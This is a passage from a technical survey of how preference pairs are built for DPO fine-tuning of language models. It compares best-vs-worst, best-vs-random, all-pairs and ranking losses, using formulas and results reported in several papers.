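| Best-vs-worst | $N(N-1)(v-u)^{N-2}$ | 3% | 3% | 94% |

Best-vs-worst almost never compares a good response with a better one. Both responses are above the median only when all five samples are, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Both are in the top quarter in about 12% of best-vs-random pairs, 6% of all-pairs comparisons, and 0.1% of best-vs-worst pairs, or about ten pairs in a best-vs-worst dataset of 10,000.

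All-pairs has the same density for any N, so sampling more responses gives more pairs per prompt but the same mix of pairs, unless the developer adds a minimum gap. At N = 5, all-pairs yields on average 2.5 comparisons per prompt between two above-median responses, about 80 times as many as best-vs-worst.

These missing comparisons matter less if quality is a single scale, so that the features separating a 95th-percentile answer from a 5th-percentile one also separate it from a 75th-percentile one. The model can then learn the finer distinction from pairs of the best and worst answers. On a mathematics prompt, however, the worst answer may be incoherent, the middling ones neat but with one wrong step, and the best correct. Pairing the best with the worst then mostly contrasts coherent text with incoherent text.

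### Larger margins, weaker connections

Pukdee and colleagues treat the loss of comparisons as one side of a trade-off that N controls. On the other side is the margin between two responses' learned rewards. For the independent version of best-vs-random, the margin in the exact solution is

$$N\log\frac{F(x,y)}{F(x,y')}+\text{a term that stays bounded as }N\text{ grows,}$$

where $F$ is the share of samples that score no higher than the response. The independent version of best-vs-worst adds a similar logarithm for the shares that score no lower. Wide margins help because a model fitted to limited data has errors in its rewards, and an error reverses the order of two responses only if it exceeds their margin.

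The price of a larger N is lower connectivity, a measure of how well the training comparisons determine the comparisons in a test set. Write $\Delta f$ for the reward difference that a reward function $f$ gives a pair. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of reward functions $f$ and $g$ that the model could represent, of

$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}$$

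When this ratio is near zero, two reward functions can nearly agree on the training pairs but disagree widely on the test pairs. The training pairs then provide little basis for choosing between them.

Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, one good, one middling and one bad. With N = 2, the middling response is in two thirds of the comparisons between different responses. Under best-vs-worst, that share falls to one quarter at N = 5 and about 3.5% at N = 10. As N grows further, almost every pair compares good with bad, so the middling response's reward has almost no effect on the loss. Under best-vs-random, the middling response's share settles near one half, because the good response is still compared with both of the others. Pukdee and colleagues describe the two limits as graphs, with a star centred on the best response for the independent version of best-vs-random and a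 single line between the best and worst responses for best-vs-worst.

Pukdee and colleagues' bounds don't establish how fast connectivity falls with N in the star case. The lower bound shrinks exponentially, but part of the upper bound does not shrink, so a steep fall is possible but unproven. When they measured connectivity directly, it fell as N rose on both synthetic and real data.

They combine the two effects in a bound on accuracy, the share of test pairs that the learned reward puts in the right order. With high probability it is at least

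$$\sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr_{\text{test}}\!\left(\left|\log\frac{F(x,y)}{F(x,y')}\right|\ge k+\frac{M}{N}\right)-\frac{D\cdot\text{Comp}(n)}{N^2k^2\lambda}\right]$$

Here $\lambda$ is the connectivity, $M$ and $D$ are constants, and $\text{Comp}(n)$ measures how hard the reward function is to estimate from $n$ pairs, which falls as $n$ grows. The probability in the bracket is the share of test pairs far enough apart that an error of size $k$ does not reverse their ranking. The fraction is the penalty for estimation error. Raising N from 2 to 8 multiplies $N^2$ by 16, so the penalty falls unless connectivity drops more than sixteenfold. With a very large number of pairs, the penalty is small either way and wide margins help less. The bound covers the independent version of best-vs-random and assumes the model can represent the exact solution.

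In their synthetic experiment, the true reward was the cosine similarity between two embeddings from a small neural network, and the test pairs covered all responses evenly. As predicted, larger N gave higher accuracy with few training pairs, but N = 2 matched or beat the larger values from 8,192 pairs upwards. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent.

The reversal did not appear on real text. Pukdee and colleagues sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, as the ground truth. Larger N again improved accuracy when there were few pairs. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. With more pairs, smaller N matched larger N but never beat it. Best-vs-worst beat best-vs-random when there were few pairs, and the two performed similarly when there were many.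 Three other base models showed the same broad pattern, with more variation between runs at small sample sizes.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the real test set did not cover all responses evenly and so depended less on connectivity. The learned reward was also only a linear function of features from a frozen language model, so fewer kinds of comparison were needed to determine it. A DPO policy with all its weights trained is much less constrained, so the missing comparisons could harm it more, although no policies were trained in these experiments.

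The margin formula also gives a reason to change the distribution that the N responses come from. The margin between two responses grows with what Pukdee and colleagues call the between mass, the share of samples that score between them. If 50% of samples fall below the lower response, 10% between the two and 40% above, the margin at N = 5 is $4\log(0.6/0.5)$, or about 0.73. If the between mass is raised to 30% and the other two shares shrink in proportion, the margin rises to about 2.3. Giving the model more responses of intermediate quality thus makes it easier to order the two responses they fall between.

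To test this, Pukdee and colleagues made responses in chosen score bands more or less common, then built best-vs-random pairs with N = 4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, more low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, and more high-scoring ones hurt substantially. This fits the prediction that safety comparisons need many mediocre responses between harmful and acceptable ones. Extra high-scoring responses also hurt on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The sampled answers there already scored about 25 on average, as did the correct test answers, while the incorrect ones averaged about 15. On UltraFeedback, thinning out the middle and upper range helped. The researchers interpret this as spreading the responses more evenly, but they call the score distributions weaker evidence there. The principle could probably have explained other results too.

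### A direct comparison of the pairing rules

In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) trained policies using several of these rules, with the same prompts and samples for each. They started from Llama-2-7B, now an old model, fine-tuned on 9,000 conversations. They took 10,300 prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between assistant replies, sampled 16 responses to each, and scored them with a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. They then ran DPO for four passes over the pairs at $\beta=0.1$, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

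Their version of all-pairs keeps every pair whose reward gap exceeds a minimum. They passed each gap through the logistic function and required a result above 0.90, 0.85 or 0.80, meaning a gap above about 2.2, 1.7 or 1.4. They evaluated each model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, and on 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval figure is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, with no correction for length. The standard error is in brackets.

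| Training data | Pairs | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 5.12 | 60.2% (2.8) |
| Fine-tuning on the best alone | – | 4.84 | 60.2% (2.8) |
| Original human preference pairs | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% (2.8) |
| Best-vs-random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% (2.6) |
| Best-vs-worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% (2.6) |
| All-pairs, gap above 2.2 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% (2.5) |
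| All-pairs, gap above 1.7 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% (2.5) |
| All-pairs, gap above 1.4 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% (2.3) |

Best-vs-worst led best-vs-random by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval, less than the standard error of either score, and by 0.27 on MT-Bench. Khaki and colleagues repeated the comparison on 12,193 prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, with a reward model trained only on that dataset's human labels. Best-vs-worst again led on MT-Bench, by 5.24 to 5.04, but best-vs-random was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, by 69.9% to 69.2%. The researchers attribute best-vs-random's weaker results to pairs in which the randomly chosen response is also good, which they expect to make training harder and noisier.

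At N = 16, both responses lie above the median in 47% of best-vs-random pairs. Under best-vs-worst the probability is 1 in 65,536, so a set of 10,300 pairs would probably contain none. Surprisingly, two datasets with so little overlap produced models this close. The two rules have very different targets for unlimited independent data, but their first-update weights are more alike. Both push the best response up with a weight of 1 and differ only in how they spread the downward push. A short LoRA run probably stays close enough to the starting model for this early similarity to persist.

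Khaki and colleagues trained models on two datasets that are presumably almost identical, which gives a rough idea of the noise. In a separate experiment, they divided the reward gaps by a temperature before applying the logistic function. A cut-off of 0.85 at a temperature of 0.8 keeps gaps above 1.39, as does a cut-off of 0.80 at the standard temperature of 1. The two datasets have 63,796 and 63,938 pairs, and the resulting models scored 77.3% and 79.7% on AlpacaEval, and 5.31 and 5.36 on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval difference is about as large as the one between best-vs-worst and best-vs-random. The MT-Bench difference is much smaller than the advantage of best-vs-worst on that benchmark, which makes that advantage somewhat more credible.

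The all-pairs models scored highest, but they also trained on more data. With a batch size of 64 and four passes, the largest all-pairs set gave about 4,000 updates and the best-vs-worst set about 640. Khaki and colleagues therefore reduced the all-pairs set with the strictest cut-off to 10,300 pairs. The resulting model scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, down from 5.44, which shrank the lead over best-vs-worst from 0.10 to 0.03. They reported no AlpacaEval score for this model. After a similar reduction on WebGPT, all-pairs scored 5.35 and best-vs-worst 5.24, but only the all-pairs run used the reward model with broader training data.

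More pairs did not always help. With the same reward model, lowering the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.80 roughly doubled the number of pairs on both HH-RLHF and WebGPT. The AlpacaEval score rose by 5.5 points on HH-RLHF but fell from 74.9% to 67.6% on WebGPT.

The cut-offs also kept only 1% to 5% of the possible pairs, which number 120 per prompt with sixteen responses, or 1.24 million over all the HH-RLHF prompts. If any pair from a prompt exceeds the minimum gap, the pair of its best and worst responses does too. The filter therefore drops prompts whose responses all score alike and takes the most pairs from prompts whose scores vary widely. The strictest setting, with about 1.2 pairs per prompt, is closer to best-vs-worst on selected prompts than to unfiltered all-pairs. Khaki and colleagues did not train a best-vs-worst model on the same prompts, so their results do not separate the effect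 of prompt selection from that of the extra pairs.

### Losses over the whole ranking

Splitting a ranking into pairs is one way to use all N responses. Another is to fit the ranking as a whole. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The best response wins against the other four, the next best wins against the remaining three, and so on. With rewards $r_1$ to $r_N$ in order from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

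$$\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_{i+1}}+\dots+e^{r_N}}$$

With N = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that DPO extends directly to the general case of N responses. The implicit reward replaces $r$, and the constant for each prompt cancels because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator.

A simpler loss keeps only the first choice, in which the best response is compared with all the others at once. A third type replaces the single winner with a target share for each response, based on its score (for example, proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$). The loss compares these targets with the shares implied by the policy's implicit rewards. This type uses the size of the gaps between the scores, which ordinary DPO discards.

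The next table gives the first-update weights for the five-response example under each loss. The positive weights in each row add up to 1 so that the rows are comparable.

| Loss | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | +0.67 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.51 | +0.35 | +0.14 | −0.18 | −0.82 |
| Best against all at once | +1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
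| Shares based on scores | +0.90 | +0.10 | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.36 |

Plackett–Luce pushes hardest on the worst response, E, because E is a losing candidate in all four choices, while A appears only in the one it wins. The model isn't symmetric, so building the ranking from the worst response upwards would put the most weight on A instead. The joint loss, which compares the best response with all the others at once, initially pushes in the same direction as best-vs-random. The two diverge later because the joint loss pushes hardest on whichever losing response has the highest implicit reward. Under the score-based shares, B gets a small upward push because it scored only one point below A.

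The weights describe only the start of training, so they can't be used to determine which loss gives the better final policy. But losses that use all N responses can still train the model in different ways. Switching from best-vs-random to the best-against-all loss adds no new direction to the first update, whereas switching to Plackett–Luce reverses the push on B and C.

### Pairs from the whole list in 2026

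Three projects from 2026 built pairs from more than two responses per prompt. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) trained models in two phases to solve mathematics problems. For each of 450 problems, they prompted a model to try eight strategies, such as working backwards or checking each step, and a judge model scored the eight solutions between 0 and 1. In the first phase, they paired the best solution with each of the other seven, giving 3,150 pairs. This includes every pair that best-vs-random could draw, so its average first-update weights are the same as those of best-vs-random.

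Mohsin and colleagues justify leaving out the remaining comparisons by noting that only 7 of the 28 possible pairs contain the best solution. The other 21 rank inferior strategies against one another. When all pairs are used, a good but not optimal strategy is rejected in some and chosen in others, which they describe as conflicting supervision. These preferences are logically consistent, since a model can rank a strategy below the best and above the worst. However, their effects on that strategy partly cancel, as with C in the five-response example, and if the only aim is to select the best strategy, the pairs among inferior ones contribute less to it.

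The second phase used 2,680 pairs, mostly of two solutions that followed the same strategy. Many of the better solutions were the model's corrections of its own low-scoring attempts. Mohsin and colleagues deliberately included pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.15, but the average gap was 0.244, slightly above the first phase's 0.214. The second-phase comparisons are finer mainly because both solutions usually follow the same strategy.

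The first phase raised the models' accuracy at choosing a strategy from 35–46% to 68–78%. Their average accuracy on the problems rose by less than one percentage point, and accuracy fell for several combinations of model and test set. The second phase brought most of the gain in answer accuracy. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accuracy on one test set went from 64.2% before training to 66.1% after the first phase and 69.8% after the second. DPO on pairs labelled only as correct or incorrect reached 65.3%.

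This result is consistent with the idea that comparing the best response with all the others does not teach the model every distinction. It does not isolate the effect of the pairing rule, because the second phase also added revised solutions and further training. The comparison with ordinary DPO changed the labels as well as the pairs, and Mohsin and colleagues do not report results for a model trained on all 28 pairs.

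*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) applied filtered all-pairs outside conversation, training small models to transcribe scanned documents in Brazilian Portuguese. Such models sometimes get stuck in a loop, repeating the same words until they reach the output limit. For each of 23,726 documents, the team collected transcriptions from four fine-tuned models and added the reference transcription. A large judge model scored all five, and the team formed all ten pairs per document. After filtering on scores and other checks, they kept 49,170 of the 237,260 pairs, about two per document. Wherever possible, they kept the looping outputs as rejected responses.

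With all-pairs, one looping output can be the rejected response against several better ones, so the model is trained away from the same failure repeatedly. DPO reduced looping in all five models tested. On the 496-page test set, the rate fell from 1.61% to 0.20% (eight pages to one) in the smallest of the final models, and from 16.1% to 4.0% (80 pages to 20) in a version of Google's Gemma. The Gemma result is much firmer because it involves more pages. Transcription quality barely changed in most of the models and fell in one. Cardoso and colleagues did not try another pairing rule, and best-vs-worst would also have rejected many of the loops, since a looping transcription is likely to be the worst of the five candidates.

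Extra pairs did not help in the smallest of the three projects. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. The chosen response was always Shakespeare's text, and the rejected one was a continuation generated by the model. They measured overlap with the original using chrF, a 0-to-100 score based on short character sequences.

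DPO improved the score by 0.28 when trained on 65 sonnets that the model had not seen in fine-tuning, each with one rejected continuation. Training with five rejected continuations for each of the same sonnets (325 pairs) brought no improvement, and the best checkpoint was at epoch 0. Training on 97 pairs from sonnets already used in fine-tuning improved the score by 0.19. The standard deviation across random seeds was also 0.28, so none of these differences is reliable.

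Feng and Yang blame the larger set's failure on repeating a narrow range of prompts too often. The five pairs for a sonnet share the same chosen text, so each pass over the data trains the model toward that text five times. Each pass also makes about 41 updates instead of nine. Their published loss omits the reference model, which would otherwise help keep the policy near its starting point. The larger set may have needed a lower learning rate or averaging over the pairs from each prompt. The InstructGPT team used such averaging when overlapping comparisons made its reward model overfit.

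## What the chosen and the rejected response each teach

Researchers disagree about which half of a pair DPO learns from, and therefore about how much the choice of rejected response matters. Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response largely determines the result. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it already writes.

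### The case for the chosen response

Pan and colleagues first address coverage, proving that if a good response never appears in the preference data, a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss leaves its probability unchanged. Training on a dataset without excellent responses would therefore not make the model more likely to write them.

The proof treats each response's implicit reward as a separate quantity, but in a real network all responses share parameters. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* and also test the update on a language model. After one gradient step on a single pair, a hand-written paraphrase of the chosen response became more probable even though it was not in the pair, while the probability of an unrelated response barely changed. Coverage is therefore better understood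 as a claim about kinds of response than about exact texts.

The second argument is that DPO can reduce to fine-tuning on the chosen responses. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed in advance and every rejected response is a fresh sample from the current policy. While the gradient weights are still close to one half, the average update is roughly

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb E_{\text{chosen}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

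The second average is exactly zero because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Lowering the probability of random samples from the policy therefore has no effect on average, so only ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses remains. Pan and colleagues carry the approximation one step further and find an extra penalty on divergence from the reference model, weighted by $\beta/2$ relative to the fine-tuning loss.

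The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for answer length. The starting model scored 12.7%. On UltraFeedback prompts, fine-tuning on the best responses gave 35.8% and DPO with fresh rejected responses gave 37.6%. On the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, the figures were 18.7% and 19.0%.

The rejected responses usually stay fixed while the policy moves away from them, and DPO keeps widening the margin between them and the chosen responses. This may be why DPO beat fine-tuning on the same chosen responses in the RS-DPO experiments.

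Pan and colleagues started their main experiments from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts from several existing sources and used a reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO at $\beta=0.1$ on different combinations of these responses and averaged three runs for each.

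| Chosen / rejected | Mean score, chosen | Mean score, rejected | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 12.7% |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% |
| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% |

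When the chosen response was the best one, replacing a high-scoring rejected response with the worst one lowered the mean rejected score by 5.3 and raised the win rate by 2.9 points. When the rejected response was the worst one, replacing a low-scoring chosen response with the best one raised the mean chosen score by 4.0 and the win rate by 10.7 points. Per unit of reward-model score, changing the chosen response raised the win rate about five times as much as changing the rejected one.

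The rejected response still had some effect. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend as its quality changes, which is a fair summary of the results across all their benchmarks and both datasets. On UltraFeedback, though, each step down in the rejected response's quality raised the LC win rate. Among the four datasets that used the best response as the chosen one, best-vs-worst also scored highest on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following instructions) and TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods). A best-vs-random dataset would mix these four pairings. If its win rate were near their average of 34.7%, best-vs-worst would lead by about two percentage points.

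Another experiment changed only the rejected responses. Widening the average reward gap this way from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another dataset, widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. Improving both responses together, with the gap nearly constant, raised the win rate by 7.1 and 8.7 percentage points.

Changing the source of the responses had a larger effect than either change in the gap. When Pan and colleagues mixed on-policy responses into 10% of the best/low data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, but the TruthfulQA score fell by about two points. They describe these as rejected responses, but their published procedure also uses the on-policy response as the chosen one when it scores higher, so the gain may not come from the rejected responses alone.

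Kim and colleagues use a model simple enough to solve to suggest why higher-quality chosen responses could speed up training. Each prompt is a list of numbers, each response is a single number, and the reward falls with the squared distance from the correct answer. Each pair contains the best of K samples and a separate independent sample, as in the independent version of best-vs-random, but the preference label is drawn with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the better response doesn't always win. In their simulation, the model reached the correct parameters faster with best-of-8 data than with ordinary pairs.

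The advantage of best-of-K sampling over random sampling depends on how wrong the model is. When its answers are far off, the best samples are unusual ones that lie towards the correct answer, and they define the minimum of the loss more sharply. When the model is nearly right, the best samples lie close to its average answer and carry less information than random ones. Best-of-K sampling should therefore help most early in training.

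The language-model test in the same paper used the best of 16 new responses and the original one. The resulting model beat ordinary DPO on 52.7% of held-out prompts, and a second round raised this to 58.6%. These figures compare the highest reward-model score among each model's eight answers, so they don't measure how quickly training converged. After the second round, the model scored 68.6% on IFEval, compared with 76.2% for ordinary DPO.

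### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues first studied a countable property, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. But DPO with a three-heading answer as chosen and a two-heading answer as rejected raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 1.1. When both answers had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

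This is a clear counterexample to a literal reading of the coverage theorem. The training answers had only two or three headings, but the pairs trained the network to use more, and it went far beyond both responses, to 81. The result is also a warning that this kind of training can increase a feature well past the amount anyone wants.

For a realistic test, they trained the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. The chosen responses came from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which is about as good as the Tülu model on average, and the rejected ones came from the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen. No judge compared the responses. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. DPO on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which has responses from much stronger models and used GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. Even pairs from the 1.5-billion and 0.5-billion models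 raised it to 59.3, although the better of those two models scores only 45.8 on average.

Geng and colleagues explain this with a logistic-regression model, in which each model is a direction in space and is better the closer it points to the true direction. Training moves the student towards one teacher and away from a weaker one, so it follows the difference between them. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosine similarity of the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher to the truth. The student can improve if

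$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\times\text{overlap},$$

where the overlap measures how far the teachers' difference points along the student's existing errors. With $\alpha_0=0.8$, $\alpha_c=0.5$ and $\alpha_r=0.3$, the left side is 0.072 even though both teachers are worse than the student. If all three make unrelated errors, the right side is typically about 0.006 in 10,000 dimensions, so the student improves. In 100 dimensions it is about 0.06, and success becomes much less certain. The student must also stop in time, since longer training fits the teachers' errors.

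They then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, always using the larger model's response as the chosen one. Benchmark gains grew with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses, up to a gap of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale of 1 to 5, and then levelled off. The quality of the chosen response also mattered, but mainly up to the level of the model being trained. The Tülu model got worse when the 72-billion-parameter model's responses were paired with those of the 32-billion or the 14-billion model. In both cases, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training.

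Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found a different weakness. If the same model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, any habit that separates the two models predicts the label. Suppose the first model has a stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the second in a share $p_r$. Guessing the label from that feature alone is then correct with probability

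$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, a rule based only on bullet points identifies the larger model's response 75% of the time. More data doesn't weaken this shortcut. In the pairs from two Qwen3 models, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in a dataset with many generators and a judge. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such length difference, but on maths prompts a classifier given only formatting could still tell one pair's responses apart, with an AUROC of 83% (50% is chance and 100% is perfect).

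The judged data improved all six models tested, while pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B made about half of them worse. For OLMo2-1B-SFT, the judged data raised scores by 4.8 points on average, and the single-pair datasets lowered them by 0.1. Drawing responses from nine models without a judge gave better results than the single-pair datasets for three of four models, but the gains were well below those from judged data.

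These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched the score from the judged OLMo 2 data when training the 7-billion-parameter version (55.0 against 54.8). The studies used different model sizes and generators, and no experiment yet shows which difference is responsible. Both support the view that a stronger model can learn from a quality gap between responses, provided that style doesn't predict the label more easily than quality does.

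### Which side carries the signal

Both groups trained the same Tülu model, so the starting point can't explain why they disagree. They disagree partly because they measured different things. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, moving the chosen response from low to best added 10.7 points to the LC win rate but only about one point each on school maths and IFEval. Geng and colleagues averaged eleven benchmarks, so a large effect on one of them changes the average only slightly. The low and medium tiers may also fall below the model's own level, where both groups would expect weaker results.

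A more basic explanation is that different halves of the pair came from the policy. When the rejected responses are the policy's own, the effects of pushing them down cancel on average, and the chosen responses supply the signal. Geng and colleagues also ran nearly the reverse experiment, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version. Pushing up random samples of a policy's own responses also cancels on average. The cancellation was only approximate here, because they took the most likely word at each step instead of sampling, but most of the signal still had to come from the rejected responses. The average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. How much a response teaches depends on how much it differs from what the policy would write by default, whether it is chosen or rejected.

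In the best-vs-worst recipe both responses come from the policy, but selection makes each of them unlike a random sample. With the initial weight of one half, the average update is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[s(u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $s(u)$ is how common responses at quantile $u$ are among the chosen responses minus how common they are among the rejected ones, both relative to random samples. The update has the form of a basic reinforcement-learning update with $s(u)$ as the reward. For best-vs-worst, $s(u)=N\big(u^{N-1}-(1-u)^{N-1}\big)$. The table gives the values for N = 5, shifted where necessary so that each row averages zero, which doesn't change the update.

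| Training data | $u=0.01$ | $u=0.1$ | $u=0.5$ | $u=0.9$ | $u=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best alone | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.69 | +2.28 | +3.80 |
| Best-vs-random | −1.25 | −1.25 | −0.86 | +2.85 | +4.75 |
| Random-vs-worst | −4.75 | −2.85 | +0.86 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Best-vs-worst | −4.80 | −3.28 | 0 | +3.28 | +4.80 |
| All-pairs | −1.96 | −1.60 | 0 | +1.60 | +1.96 |

The best-vs-random row is exactly 1.25 times the fine-tuning row, and for any N the factor is $N/(N-1)$. So on average, a random rejected response changes the size of the first update but not its direction. Using the worst response instead also pushes the model away from responses at the bottom of the range.

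This pattern, which depends on the difference between the two frequencies, holds at the start of training. The targets for unlimited independent pairs depend on their ratio instead. The two views of DPO are therefore compatible when the data is on-policy. The best response teaches the model about the top of the range and the worst teaches it about the bottom, and which matters more depends on what the evaluation measures.

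### Rejected responses from smaller models

Rejected responses can differ in ways other than quality. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only which model wrote the rejected response. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, then ran DPO on 24,248 further problems. The chosen response was always a correct GPT-4o solution, and the rejected response always failed at least one test.

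In all 18 combinations tested, rejected responses from a smaller model worked better than those from the fine-tuned student or the original model of the same size. For the 14-billion-parameter student, using a 3-billion-parameter model instead of the original 14-billion one raised the share of sampled programs that passed by 3.1 points, and the gain on mathematics problems was 1.9 points. Replacing the original model's rejected responses with those of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a random share at a time, raised the pass rate from 59.7% to 63.3%.

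Cai and colleagues attribute this to how much a wrong answer differs from the correct one. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the central operation wrong. A program that finds the largest number but returns zero if that number is negative has the right central operation and fails only on lists of negative numbers. A capable student's errors are more often near misses like this, so it has less contrast to learn from.

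The rejected response must still have some content, however. For the three larger students, replacing it with meaningless text of the same length did little better than fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Wrong programs taken from other problems worked better than meaningless text at every student size, whether or not their words were shuffled. Part of what a model learns from a rejected response is therefore unrelated to that response's particular error.

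Their most direct test varied how likely the rejected response was under the student's reference model. For each problem, they sampled eight wrong programs from one source and chose either a likely or an unlikely one as the rejected response. They kept only problems where the alternatives passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, rejecting unlikely programs gave a pass rate of 63.1%, and rejecting likely ones gave 61.9%.

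Worst-of-N responses resemble the less useful kind in this study because the policy wrote them itself. But the comparison is indirect, because the study's chosen responses came from GPT-4o and its rejected ones were not the lowest-scored of a batch. If a developer paired the policy's own best response with a smaller model's failure, the label would also indicate which model wrote each text, which would encourage the shortcuts Curci and colleagues describe. The nearest equivalent within best-vs-worst pairing would be to choose, among several equally bad samples, the one with the lowest probability under the reference model.

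### Where the lost probability goes

The DPO loss, like the squared loss of Gui and colleagues, can keep falling while both responses become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues studied the drop in the chosen response's probability, called likelihood displacement, in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024).

To see how it happens, write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step on the pair moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, which changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

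$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

A training step on a pair lowers the chosen response's probability when the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is large enough. This displacement within a pair comes from shared parameters. If each response had its own parameter, the step would always raise the chosen response's probability. Near-duplicates are most at risk because their gradients are almost the same. This favours best-vs-worst pairing over best-vs-random, which more often pairs responses of similar quality. However, responses with similar scores don't always have similar text.

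Other pairs can cause displacement too. Kim and colleagues used 64 prompts for which ChatGPT had written both responses. When they took a training step on one pair alone, the chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable. But when they took one step on all the pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less probable. They attribute this to similarities in meaning between responses to different prompts.

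When training lowers the probability of a rejected response, the model's own predictions partly determine which other responses gain probability. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose it gives three possible tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the rejected response contains the third. One gradient step of size 1 on the scores behind these probabilities changes them to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The most likely token gains probability, and the second loses about half of its own, although no pair included it. If the rejected response contains the most likely token instead, the same step gives 88.2%, 10.7% and 1.1%, so the alternatives gain probability. Lowering the probability of unlikely text therefore concentrates the distribution on text that was already likely, whether or not that text is good.

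On this account, responses from other models are more exposed than on-policy ones, because they contain more tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. On-policy best-vs-worst pairs have a further advantage at the first update, where a small average step raises the policy's expected value of $s(u)$, so probability shifts, on balance, to higher-ranked responses. This isn't guaranteed for pairs written by other models. Even with on-policy pairs, the guarantee weakens as the policy moves away from the model that wrote the samples, and it doesn't stop an individual chosen response from losing probability.

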